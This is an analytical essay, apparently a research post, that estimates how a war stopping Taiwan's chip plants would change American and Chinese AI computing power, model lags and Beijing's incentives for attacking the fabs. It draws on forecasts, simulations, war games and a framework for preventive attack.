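The American loss depends heavily on how fast supply would have grown in peacetime. The table's 60% is cautious because it follows TSMC's forecasts for its AI revenue, which don't reflect the extra computing power that each new generation of chip provides for the same money. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold growth had continued for three more years, US-aligned developers would have had 776 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029, and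 their loss would be 92%. Shortages of electricity and money would have slowed such growth, so the true loss is probably between 60% and 92%.

H100-equivalents may also understate how useful the missing chips would have been. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are much better at this work than you would expect from their arithmetic speed. A developer that had to keep using its 2026 chips would miss those improvements as well as the extra raw computing power.

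Even so, the American stock does not shrink in any of these cases. In the middle case it grows from 45 million to 65 million, which is more than the whole world has now. The United States would lose growth that its companies have already planned for and borrowed against. The ratio of the American stock to China's falls from 13 to about 8, but the difference between them grows from about 41 million to 57 million, because US-aligned developers still add more chips each year than China does.

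### How long the chips would last

Retirements matter more in a war, because new chips no longer make up for them. Good public figures on how long AI chips last under heavy use are scarce, and ChinaTalk's count doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, but that period reflects when they expect to replace a chip, which may be long before it fails. In peacetime they often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but they would keep the old ones if they couldn't get new ones.

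Most of the world's AI computing power is also new. The total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.6-fold since, so only about 13% of the computing power in use at the end of 2026 will date from before 2025. If every chip lasted exactly five years, only that 13% would be gone by the end of 2029. The rest would be lost in 2030 and 2031, when the chips bought in 2025 and 2026 turned five.

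Steady breakdowns would do more damage in the early years. Retirements hurt the United States more than China because the American lead consists mainly of chips the country already has. The table's worst case for the United States uses the same retirement rate for both countries. The overtaking date also depends on the assumption that, after 2029, American supply stays at 3 million a year while Chinese supply doubles annually.

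| Chips retired each year | Compute ratio at the end of 2029 | China overtakes in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 2033 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 2032 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 2031 |

China's chips might well fail faster than America's, which would delay these dates. Nvidia does not service clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk notes that nobody knows how easily other engineers can repair them. Chinese-made chips may also have problems that outsiders cannot see. American data centres would have trouble with repairs too, because many spare parts come from Taiwan, but they could reuse parts from failed servers.

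Chip lifetimes would matter most if recovery were slow. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction, made in a discussion, that world microprocessor production would be at the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years. American developers could get through 20 months with the chips they have. After 15 years almost none of those chips would be working, so the size of the stock in 2027 would hardly matter.

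### Which inputs matter most

In the middle case, the compute ratio at the end of 2029 is 8.2. Changing one input at a time from that case shows how much each affects the ratio.

| Input | Range | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Output of captured fabs | 5 million in each of 2028 and 2029, or nothing | 3.6 to 8.2 |
| China's own supply | High or low | 6.0 to 13.1 |
| Supply left to US-aligned developers | Low or high | 6.5 to 9.9 |
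| China's stock at the start | 5.2 or 2.7 million | 6.8 to 9.2 |
| Chips retired each year | 25% or none | 7.1 to 8.2 |

Captured fabs could lower the ratio more than anything else in the table. Making 5 million H100-equivalents a year there is far beyond what China could plausibly do under a full embargo, but it is possible if the embargo failed. Even 5 million a year would not put China ahead by 2029. The captured fabs would have to supply almost 14 million a year for China's stock to equal America's after three years, even with China's own supply at its highest and American supply at its lowest. That is nearly half of what US-aligned developers received from all sources in 2026.

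China could also get Taiwanese chips through a settlement, without running the fabs against other countries' wishes. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that Taiwan's output could be bargained over. If China blockaded the island or seized some outlying islands, the United States might loosen export controls or share TSMC's or ASML's technology as part of a deal. American developers would keep their supply, so they would lose little. But the ratio of American to Chinese computing power could still fall, because China now gets so little of Taiwan's output that a modest share would multiply its yearly supply.

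Aside from the inputs that involve captured plants, China's own supply affects the ratio most. An extra million chips would increase China's small stock by a large percentage but barely change the American total. The condition of SMIC's machines and the supply of Chinese HBM therefore matter more to the ratio than another packaging plant in Arizona.

When China would overtake the United States depends mainly on how fast each country's supply grows after 2029. In the middle case, if American supply stayed at its 2029 level of 9 million H100-equivalents a year and China's doubled annually, China would overtake in 2034. That is only a year later than in the worst case without retirements, although the United States starts the period with 13 million more H100-equivalents and three times the yearly supply. If Chinese supply grew by half each year, China would overtake around the end of 2037. If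 American supply grew as fast as China's, China would never overtake, because it would start out adding fewer chips each year.

American supply is very unlikely to stay flat into the 2030s, because several half-built plants would be finished by then and AI companies would badly need chips. China's supply is just as unlikely to double every year while its fabs lack foreign parts. So China could probably overtake the United States before the mid-2030s only if Taiwan had working fabs or the American rebuilding effort failed.

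### A simulation based on AI 2027

The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reaches a much more pessimistic result for the United States. It uses numbers from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In May 2025, OpenBrain's chips perform 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month, about nine times DeepCent's 7.2 × 10²⁵. DeepCent's compute grows faster, fivefold a year compared with 3.4-fold for OpenBrain, so if those rates continued, the companies would be level in January 2031 even without a war.

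The simulation then adds several events:

- An invasion, in March or November 2026, cuts OpenBrain's deliveries of new chips to an eighteenth.
- The US government gives OpenBrain the compute of its American rivals when the invasion begins, which multiplies its stock by 2.5. DeepCent gets the same boost from Chinese rivals in May 2026.
- In some runs, China steals one of OpenBrain's AI models in January 2027, and DeepCent's progress jumps to match OpenBrain's.

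In one version, each company's rate of progress rises with the square root of its compute, so four times the compute doubles the rate. If China steals the model, a March invasion then cuts the American lead to three months and a November invasion cuts it to eight. Without the theft, OpenBrain keeps its lead. In the other version, progress is directly proportional to compute. After a November invasion, the companies have then done about the same total amount of computing by the autumn of 2028, 41 months after May 2025. The post concludes that almost any further trouble in the American economy could end the country's lead.

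The result depends on an assumption that contradicts the post's text. According to the text, an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but the code cuts only OpenBrain's deliveries. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year and passes OpenBrain's about 13 months after a November 2026 invasion.

DeepCent catches up in 13 months if its deliveries keep growing during the war. If they stay at their level at the start of the war while OpenBrain's reduced deliveries keep growing 3.4-fold a year, as they do in the code, DeepCent never catches up. If both companies' deliveries stay flat, DeepCent needs almost three years.

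Fivefold growth was a bold assumption even for peacetime, since Epoch expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 without foreign memory chips. The simulation also compares two companies rather than the national stocks of computing power that a war would affect. Giving OpenBrain its rivals' chips strengthens OpenBrain but doesn't increase America's total.

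## Would an advantage in computing power become an advantage in AI?

An advantage in computing power would probably become an advantage in AI, though compute affects how much AI a country can run more than how good its best published model is. US-aligned developers have about 13 times as much compute as Chinese developers, yet by one common measure the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American one. Chinese developers stay this close partly by renting American chips and learning from American models. A war over Taiwan would probably end both, so a compute advantage could matter more after the war than it does now.

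### Three uses for the same chips

Developers use AI chips for training, experiments and serving users. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test new methods. Serving means running the finished model to answer questions or to work through long tasks by itself as an agent.

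Developers have usually trained each generation of models with more compute than the last. CSIS says GPT-4 required about 25,000 GPUs and reports estimates that a leading model in 2030 could need millions. If the supply of new chips stopped, a developer could gather that many only by taking chips from its other work.

Running models for customers would suffer first, because demand keeps growing. Agents can use tens or hundreds of times as much computation as simple chats, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). A company with a fixed number of chips has to raise prices, limit use, offer a smaller model or cut back on experiments. Customers wouldn't notice fewer experiments, but the company's methods would improve more slowly.

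### How far behind are Chinese models?

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led this group with a score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best American model now scores 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

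Other estimates are longer, mainly because they use different tests.

| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
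| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures:

*chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. Its results in CAISI's own evaluation varied widely. It solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics contest, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

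The most likely explanation is that developers prepare for well-known tests, deliberately or not. Some skills may also be harder to catch up on. In a British and American government evaluation of hacking ability, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Chinese models are therefore probably three or four months behind on familiar tasks and about eight months behind on unfamiliar ones, although K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap on unfamiliar tasks.

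### Why the lag is so short

Better methods let developers do more with the same chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a fixed set of chips becomes about 2.8 times as productive each year.

A rough formula converts a compute gap into a time lag, if both sides use equally good methods and put the same share of their chips into training:

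*lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(follower's yearly growth)*

The follower's growth comes from both additional chips and better methods. China's stock of chips grew about 1.9-fold in 2026, which together with better methods makes its total growth about 5.3-fold. The table applies the formula to the current stocks and to the middle case for a war that starts in January 2027.

| Situation | Compute ratio | China's yearly growth | Implied lag |
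|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 13 | 5.3-fold | 18 months |
| End of 2029, plants kept trading | 17.5 | 4.8-fold | 22 months |
| End of 2029, plants stopped | 8.2 | 3.7-fold | 19 months |

Stopping the plants would more than halve the ratio of American to Chinese computing power but shorten China's implied lag in AI by only three months, because Chinese developers would also catch up more slowly. The United States could therefore lose less of its lead than the fall in the ratio suggests.

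The formula also predicts a lag of 18 months today, far longer than any measured lag. One reason is that a developer can train a good model without using a country's whole stock of chips. CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can bring together enough chips for at least one company to match the American leaders. When it wrote, it thought China could already assemble 100,000 GPUs, as many as the largest American training runs were using.

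Many of those chips have been American. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* says Moonshot reportedly pieced together capacity from several cloud companies while developing Kimi K3. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. By Raschka's measure, a model that was two months behind at its release would then be 14 months behind before its successor appeared.

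Chinese developers also learn from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can save much of the work of learning how to produce good answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this on an "industrial scale", as Lv and Zhang reported in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. American companies have since strengthened their defences against this.

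The contribution of distillation is disputed. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), an article on whether K3.1 Pro restored the reputation of Chinese models, argues that distillation cannot explain Moonshot's success. Moonshot credits changes to the model's design, and K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after the new defences were in place. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on a demanding test of programming agents, just below the 66.4 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

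That is good evidence that Moonshot can improve without unlimited access to American models. Distillation may still have been important, since Moonshot could have collected useful outputs earlier. According to the same article, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models between late July and K3.1 Pro's appearance in October. Tighter defences may have contributed to that, but so may the shortage of chips.

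Wartime restrictions could be much stricter. American companies could refuse all Chinese customers and publish less of their research. Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned and their copies of every open model, but they would have to find more of the next improvements themselves, which would require computing power for experiments.

### A small lag in quality and a large gap in use

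Training a model once takes much less computing power than running it for everyone who wants it. If both countries had the same model and used the same share of their chips to serve it, US-aligned developers could run about 13 times as many copies at once, although a test comparing one copy with another would show no difference.

Chinese companies have already had trouble serving their customers. In April 2026 Caixin Global reported outages, rationing and price rises at MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an article on how Chinese AI companies are trying to grow despite scarce compute, reports that users of DeepSeek's chat service began running into limits on 15 November. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that in the same month Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business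 would grow more slowly until 2028.

Serving users also takes chips away from research. Lin, of Alibaba, said Chinese companies were "stretched thin" and used most of their resources to meet current demand, according to Whalesbook's *China AI Lag Widens on US Chip Sanctions, Developers Warn*. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and start-ups, speaking at a conference in Beijing, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate shortages, since complaints might win them state support or permission to import chips, but they have much less reason to turn away their own users.

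The popularity of Chinese models is weak evidence of how much AI China could run with its own chips in a war, because the models don't have to run on Chinese chips. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud. In mid-July, Chinese companies supplied the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers, according to Fortune (2026). Those rankings show that Chinese models are good and cheap enough for many jobs.

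Comparisons of released models could also miss part of the gap. Raschka counts from the day the public could first use an American model and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company had used a model internally for four months before releasing it, a Chinese model three months behind by Raschka's count would actually be seven months behind. A company might also keep its best model private because it lacked the chips to serve it to the public, so a wartime shortage would make public comparisons even less reliable.

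When AI systems help with AI research, the side that can run more of them can also end up with better ones. A company that can run many more agents can try more ideas and write more experimental code, although its agents would still compete with the experiments for chips. The number of agents matters more as AI does more of the research.

### Pooling chips

A government facing a shortage could gather chips from many companies into one project, or order companies to move chips from consumer services to research. CSIS expects China to centralise its computing power even in peacetime. In 2022 China began building a national network meant to share computing power across the country like electricity. The network's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second. CSIS calculates that five leading American AI companies had about 30 times that much at the end of 2024.

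Beijing probably has more power than Washington to order companies to put their chips into one project, but it has fewer chips to draw on. If the five largest American cloud companies still own 71% of the world's AI compute, they have on average more than 7 million H100-equivalents each, about twice as many as all of China. So even if Beijing put every chip in the country into one project, one of these companies could match it with about half of its own chips.

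American companies rent out many of their AI chips and have borrowed heavily in expectation of the income, so they would resist giving up their customers unless the government paid or forced them to. China's difficulty is technical, because its stock is a mixture of old Nvidia chips, weaker export models and several kinds of Chinese processor, scattered across many data centres. Software that trains a model well on one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another, and slow connections between sites leave chips idle while data arrives. These chips are easier to use for serving models to users or for separate experiments than for one very large training run.

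Pooling computing power would help China most if American developers kept working separately. Five American companies that each train a similar model repeat much of the same work, whereas a single Chinese project would do it once. But a single project can commit its pooled resources to a mistaken approach, and rival companies sometimes find better methods because they disagree. The United States has more computing power to reallocate, but China might reallocate its own sooner.

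### How much would AI slow down?

Losing Taiwan's plants would almost certainly slow AI everywhere. In the middle case, US-aligned developers would have about two and a half years' less hardware than planned by the end of 2029. The delay to AI would be shorter if methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, developers would make 21 to 25 months' worth of progress in three years of war, leaving them about 11 to 15 months behind.

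That is optimistic, because finding better methods takes experiments. If the shortage doubled the halving time to 16 months, the delay would be roughly two years. Scarcity can also make researchers use their chips more carefully. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, credits Chinese companies with responding to export controls by innovating. But those companies could also learn from rivals with plenty of compute. If every developer were short of chips, fewer could make the discoveries that take a lot of compute and that others now copy with little.

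In their 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, with Taiwan the main worry, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042. Together, these gave a 30% chance that war would cause such a delay.

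The 40% estimate starts from six expert forecasters, who in 2021 put the chance of a deadly China–Taiwan conflict within five years at 14%. The same yearly risk over 15 years gives 36%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards a somewhat lower figure, then raised it. They thought progress towards AGI would itself make war more likely, because a rival might attack if it expected AI to destroy its economy or military power.

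War contributed little to their low forecast of 0.4%. Without it, the forecast would have been just under 0.6%. They also expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, to arrive in the last few years before then, so even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to lower their estimate of the risk substantially. If their 40% chance of a severe war is spread evenly over 20 years, the chance is about 12% in the first five years and 23% in the first ten.

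Newer forecasts cover parts of the question. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a prediction market that put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The writer thought the first figure was a bit high and had bet against it. The post also criticizes AI forecasters for generally leaving out a war that begins for reasons unrelated to AI, and calls for up-to-date estimates of how such a war would affect their predicted dates. Nobody seems to have published an update to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation.

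### If transformative AI is near or far away

If transformative AI were only a year away when the plants stopped, developers would have to build it mostly with chips they already owned. In the middle case, US-aligned developers would have about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of the expected 93 million. That might delay them, but they would still have more than ten times as much compute as Chinese developers. Pooling existing chips and keeping unreleased models secret would matter more than any new fab, because governments could do either within months.

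If the interval were three to five years, the missing chip deliveries would matter much more, because developers would be trying to train several new generations of models on a stock that had barely grown. A fall in the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would also give Chinese developers a greater chance of catching up through a better method or a well-run national project.

Over ten years, new fabs would matter more than the existing stock of chips, because most of the chips from 2026 would wear out. In the middle case, US-aligned developers would receive about five times as many new H100-equivalents as Chinese developers in 2029. If supply then stayed constant on both sides, the ratio of US-aligned to Chinese stocks would gradually fall from eight towards five as the old chips wore out.

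## Could Beijing gain from the loss of Taiwan's fabs?

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, Beijing could narrow America's lead in computing power. But by 2029 China would have only about half the computing power it would have had with the fabs running, and its economy would suffer badly. AI alone is therefore unlikely to make China start a war, but it could influence when China moves against Taiwan and what Chinese forces do with the fabs.

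### The argument that China has a reason to cut the supply

Analysts have long described Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield", meaning that China would not attack an island whose chips it needed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued in August 2025 that American policy was weakening this protection and could turn the fabs into a target. Their argument runs as follows:

- Export controls keep Taiwan's best chips from China, so China has less to lose if production stops.
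- American developers owe much of their lead to those chips.
- Cutting off the supply would slow American AI and give China a chance to catch up or pull ahead.
- If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was close to a breakthrough they could not match, they might try to slow it down, as Washington has tried to slow China.
- Taking Taiwan would do this and achieve unification as well.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick present AI as an extra incentive and expect politics to remain China's main consideration. They also don't claim that China would want the plants destroyed. A blockade could stop exports to the United States without damaging them.

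Beijing's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, cited as evidence of its growing willingness to escalate, are weak evidence that it would go to war, because it can relax a trade restriction in return for concessions but cannot take back an invasion.

The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable* argues, by contrast, that if the world needed Taiwan for AI infrastructure as well as chips, more countries would have reason to defend the island, and threatening it would become riskier. Dependence on Taiwan probably does make a cut-off more damaging to the United States, but it probably also gives Washington more reason to fight. Beijing would be tempted to cause a cut-off only if it thought Washington would stay out or lose.

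### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think this incentive is strongest now and will weaken as TSMC's foreign plants become able to operate without Taiwan. They did not expect that to happen before 2030. Several political events fall in the same period. Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, and the Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

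American plants have made progress since then. Goldstein (2026) welcomes TSMC's $250 billion investment in the United States as encouraging for American industry in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. But most of the capacity will arrive late. If the AI competition reaches "a decisive stage" before then, as Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations suggests it might, China's incentive would last until the competition was decided, and the Arizona plants would have little effect on it.

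The Stimson Center even expects the United States and Taiwan to become more dependent on each other. It cites the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on chip supply chains that Taiwan supports and 14 countries had signed by April 2026. Any opportunity for Beijing to gain from the loss of Taiwan's fabs is therefore shrinking slowly, and losing Taiwan's chips in 2030 would still do the United States great harm.

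A shrinking opportunity pushes a country to act early only if waiting has no advantages, and China has several reasons to wait. Its chipmakers are expanding, so with each year that passes, it would lose a smaller share of its AI chips in a war. Its toolmakers are also learning to build replacements for foreign machines, which would make an embargo easier to survive.

The United States might also become less willing to fight for Taiwan once it can make its own chips. Goldstein instead worries that TSMC's American investment will give Washington a larger economic stake in Taiwan and draw it into a war. That could happen while the new plants still depend on Taiwanese engineers and packaging, but over a longer period, having its own supply would give the United States less reason to fight for Taiwan's.

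### What China still gets from Taiwan

The claim that China has little left to lose has become more accurate for AI chips since 2025. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026) reported in June that Taiwan was considering much stricter controls, mainly to stop smuggling. At the time, selling AI chips to China without permission broke American rules but was not a crime in Taiwan. *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the new controls would apply to every customer in mainland China. It quoted a mainland expert who warned that Taiwan risked becoming a "hollowed-out island".

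Beijing is reducing the trade too, by restricting imports of Nvidia chips and considering a ban on the use of foreign foundries. Hsiao takes the proposed ban as a sign that Xi does not want Taiwan for its fabs, because a leader who planned to seize them would be unlikely to prepare Chinese AI companies to do without them. This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to get chips, but a weaker one against the idea that it would invade to keep them from America, since a government planning that would also want its companies to stop relying on Taiwan. The most likely explanation for the proposed ban is that Washington has cut off Chinese companies before and Beijing expects it to do so again.

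China would still lose a lot if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, because its AI developers use many foreign chips and its wider economy is more exposed to chip disruptions than America's. The deterrent known as the silicon shield has weakened for AI but not for the rest of Chinese industry.

### Does Beijing believe that AGI is near?

China would have a much stronger reason to cut the supply if its leaders expected AGI soon and thought that whichever country built it first would dominate the other. Outsiders know little about what they think. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent, and suggest that Beijing may be betting that the excitement is overblown. Chinese policy has put more weight on using AI in fields such as robotics, and Chinese researchers are also trying approaches other than large language models.

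Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They think governments with no experience of such systems will probably dismiss the danger as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. But they also expect an American race for superintelligence to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

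Beijing does take AI seriously in its diplomacy. Hsiao reports that it agreed with Washington in May 2026 on the importance of safety measures, and that the two governments planned their first official talks on AI for September. That shows concern about AI's dangers, but governments might want such talks even if they thought AGI was decades away.

A Chinese leader who wanted to stop AGI by cutting off chips would also have to act early. American developers would keep the chips they already had, so China could cause a long delay only by acting several years before AGI arrived, when the evidence that it was coming would be weakest.

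*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. The essay was discussing strikes on data centres and other AI sites, but the objection is even stronger for fabs, because destroying them would not interrupt a project in its final months, as a strike on a data centre could.

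### How AI compares with Beijing's other aims

Hsiao argues that Beijing wants Taiwan whether or not the island brings any economic benefit. The Chinese Communist Party treated unification as part of China's national revival long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his personal legacy to it. If he invades, it will probably be mainly for those reasons.

According to the German Marshall Fund, Beijing would prefer to pressure Taiwan into unification without open war, and neither an invasion nor a full blockade is imminent or inevitable. Chinese forces have practised blockades and missile strikes in large drills, which Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, has called rehearsals. The drills make an attack easier to carry out, but they are also a way to put pressure on Taiwan. Unification without war would probably leave the fabs running, so it would not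 cause the sudden American shortage that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe.

The economic cost is another reason for China not to attack Taiwan for the sake of AI. Lowy cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war could cost the world $10 trillion, about a tenth of global output in 2024. Bloomberg's newer estimate puts China's first-year loss at less than half of South Korea's 23%, so perhaps a tenth of the Chinese economy, or roughly $2 trillion. China spends about $50 billion a year on its chip industry, so $2 trillion would cover 40 years of that spending. China couldn't immediately get a working EUV machine with that money, but it could fund many attempts to build one.

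A rough calculation shows how strongly Chinese leaders would have to believe in AGI for an attack to make sense on AI grounds alone. It would have to satisfy this condition:

*chance that AGI is near and decisive × reduction in the chance of American dominance × harm from American dominance > cost of war*

Suppose Xi thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near and decisive, and that in that case cutting off Taiwan's chips would reduce the chance of American dominance by 10 percentage points. The overall reduction would be 2 points, so he would have to consider American dominance 50 times as bad as the war for the war to seem worthwhile. If he instead put the chance of AGI at 80% and the reduction at 30 points, he would only have to consider it about four times as bad. These numbers are invented, but a leader convinced that AGI is near and decisive could reach a very different decision from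 one who doubts it. A leader who feared the end of Communist Party rule might well consider American dominance four times as bad as a deep recession, though war would also risk defeat or nuclear escalation.

The condition is also easier to meet if Beijing already wants Taiwan for political reasons. Unification would then justify many of China's losses from an attack, and a modest benefit in AI could persuade an undecided Beijing to attack, or to attack a year or two earlier.

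### Would China want the plants destroyed or intact?

Destroying Taiwan's fabs could roughly halve the ratio of American to Chinese computing power by the end of 2029, which would have some appeal for Beijing if it considered only its gap with America. A Chinese strategist might also see little reason to preserve the fabs if foreign suppliers would refuse to serve them after China captured them.

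A Chinese army that controlled Taiwan's chip plants could stop shipments to America without destroying anything. Even under an embargo, intact plants would be worth more to China than destroyed ones, for their equipment and as leverage in negotiations. Taiwan's economy would also be easier to govern if its largest company still existed. The Chinese commentators who want to guarantee TSMC's independence after unification reason in a similar way.

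Whether China wanted to preserve the fabs would probably depend on how the war was going. If it expected to hold the island, it would want them intact. If the invasion was failing, the fabs would soon supply American developers again, and Beijing might want to destroy them before withdrawing. It might also accept damage from the start if slowing American AI was its highest priority. Attacking the fabs would anger the Taiwanese people whom Beijing says it wants to win over, and would hurt countries it hoped to keep neutral.

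A blockade would let Beijing reduce the American chip supply but still be able to restore it later. A blockade is therefore more flexible than missiles, although fabs that ran out of power or chemicals might take a long time to restart.

### What happens in Intelligence Rising and AI 2027

In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI, players have invaded Taiwan for its chips. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and the other two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

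The teams compete to build AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each turn represents two years. A team divides its research effort among branches of AI and chooses up to two policy actions, from funding universities to blockading an island. Teams choose before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

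In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and took over TSMC's plants. These invasions significantly set back American and other Western companies. In some games China also restarted the plants and increased its own computing power, so the players representing China were trying to capture the fabs rather than destroy them. Across the games, losing chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and fighting over Taiwan was usually important but not decisive.

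In quite a few of the games, the team in second place attacked near the end to stop the leader from finishing its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games greatly increased their concern about a war over AI.

*AI 2027* treats Taiwan more briefly. Chinese leaders consider a blockade or an invasion as China falls behind, and both countries move military forces around the island after China steals an American model. But neither of the scenario's two endings includes an invasion. The forum simulation added the invasion that cuts off OpenBrain's chips.

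The result from Intelligence Rising doesn't show that the chance of invasion is one in three. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games counted as recent. If China invaded in five of 15 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%, even if the games were a fair sample of real decisions.

The games are a biased sample. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected so that players would take it seriously, although they later found the pace surprisingly accurate. Players usually knew more about AI than the general public, and many worked on its risks or were training to do so. Most were American or European, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Real Chinese leaders also have to think about jobs, rivals in the party and the possibility of losing a war, while players face no real consequences for invading.

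The game's three facilitators also helped design it, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper, and they had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits and present the game mainly as a teaching tool. The game shows that people who know the subject find an invasion for computing power plausible, and *AI 2027* shows that its writers do, but neither can show how likely an invasion is.

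### A framework for preventive attack

In political science, a preventive attack is one a state launches to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios to examine whether AGI could lead to such attacks. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. War appeared more likely if a state was trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to stop a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

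In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables on which the framework is based. All four apply to a fight over chip plants, though none was designed for that purpose.

| Variable | How it applies to a Chinese attack on America's chip supply |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Most dangerous if Beijing expects a large, sudden and lasting American advantage |
| Whether the attack would work | It would cut new supply but leave America's existing chips alone |
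| What it would cost | A recession, sanctions, and possibly war with a nuclear power |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | More dangerous if Beijing expects to fight over Taiwan anyway, or expects American coercion later |

Beijing does not have much reason at present to fear a permanent defeat in AI. America has a large lead in computing power, but Chinese developers still release comparable models within months of the American leaders. Beijing would have more reason to fear defeat if AI systems began improving themselves quickly in American data centres. Slow adoption by armies and businesses would reduce that fear, because Beijing would have time to copy what worked.

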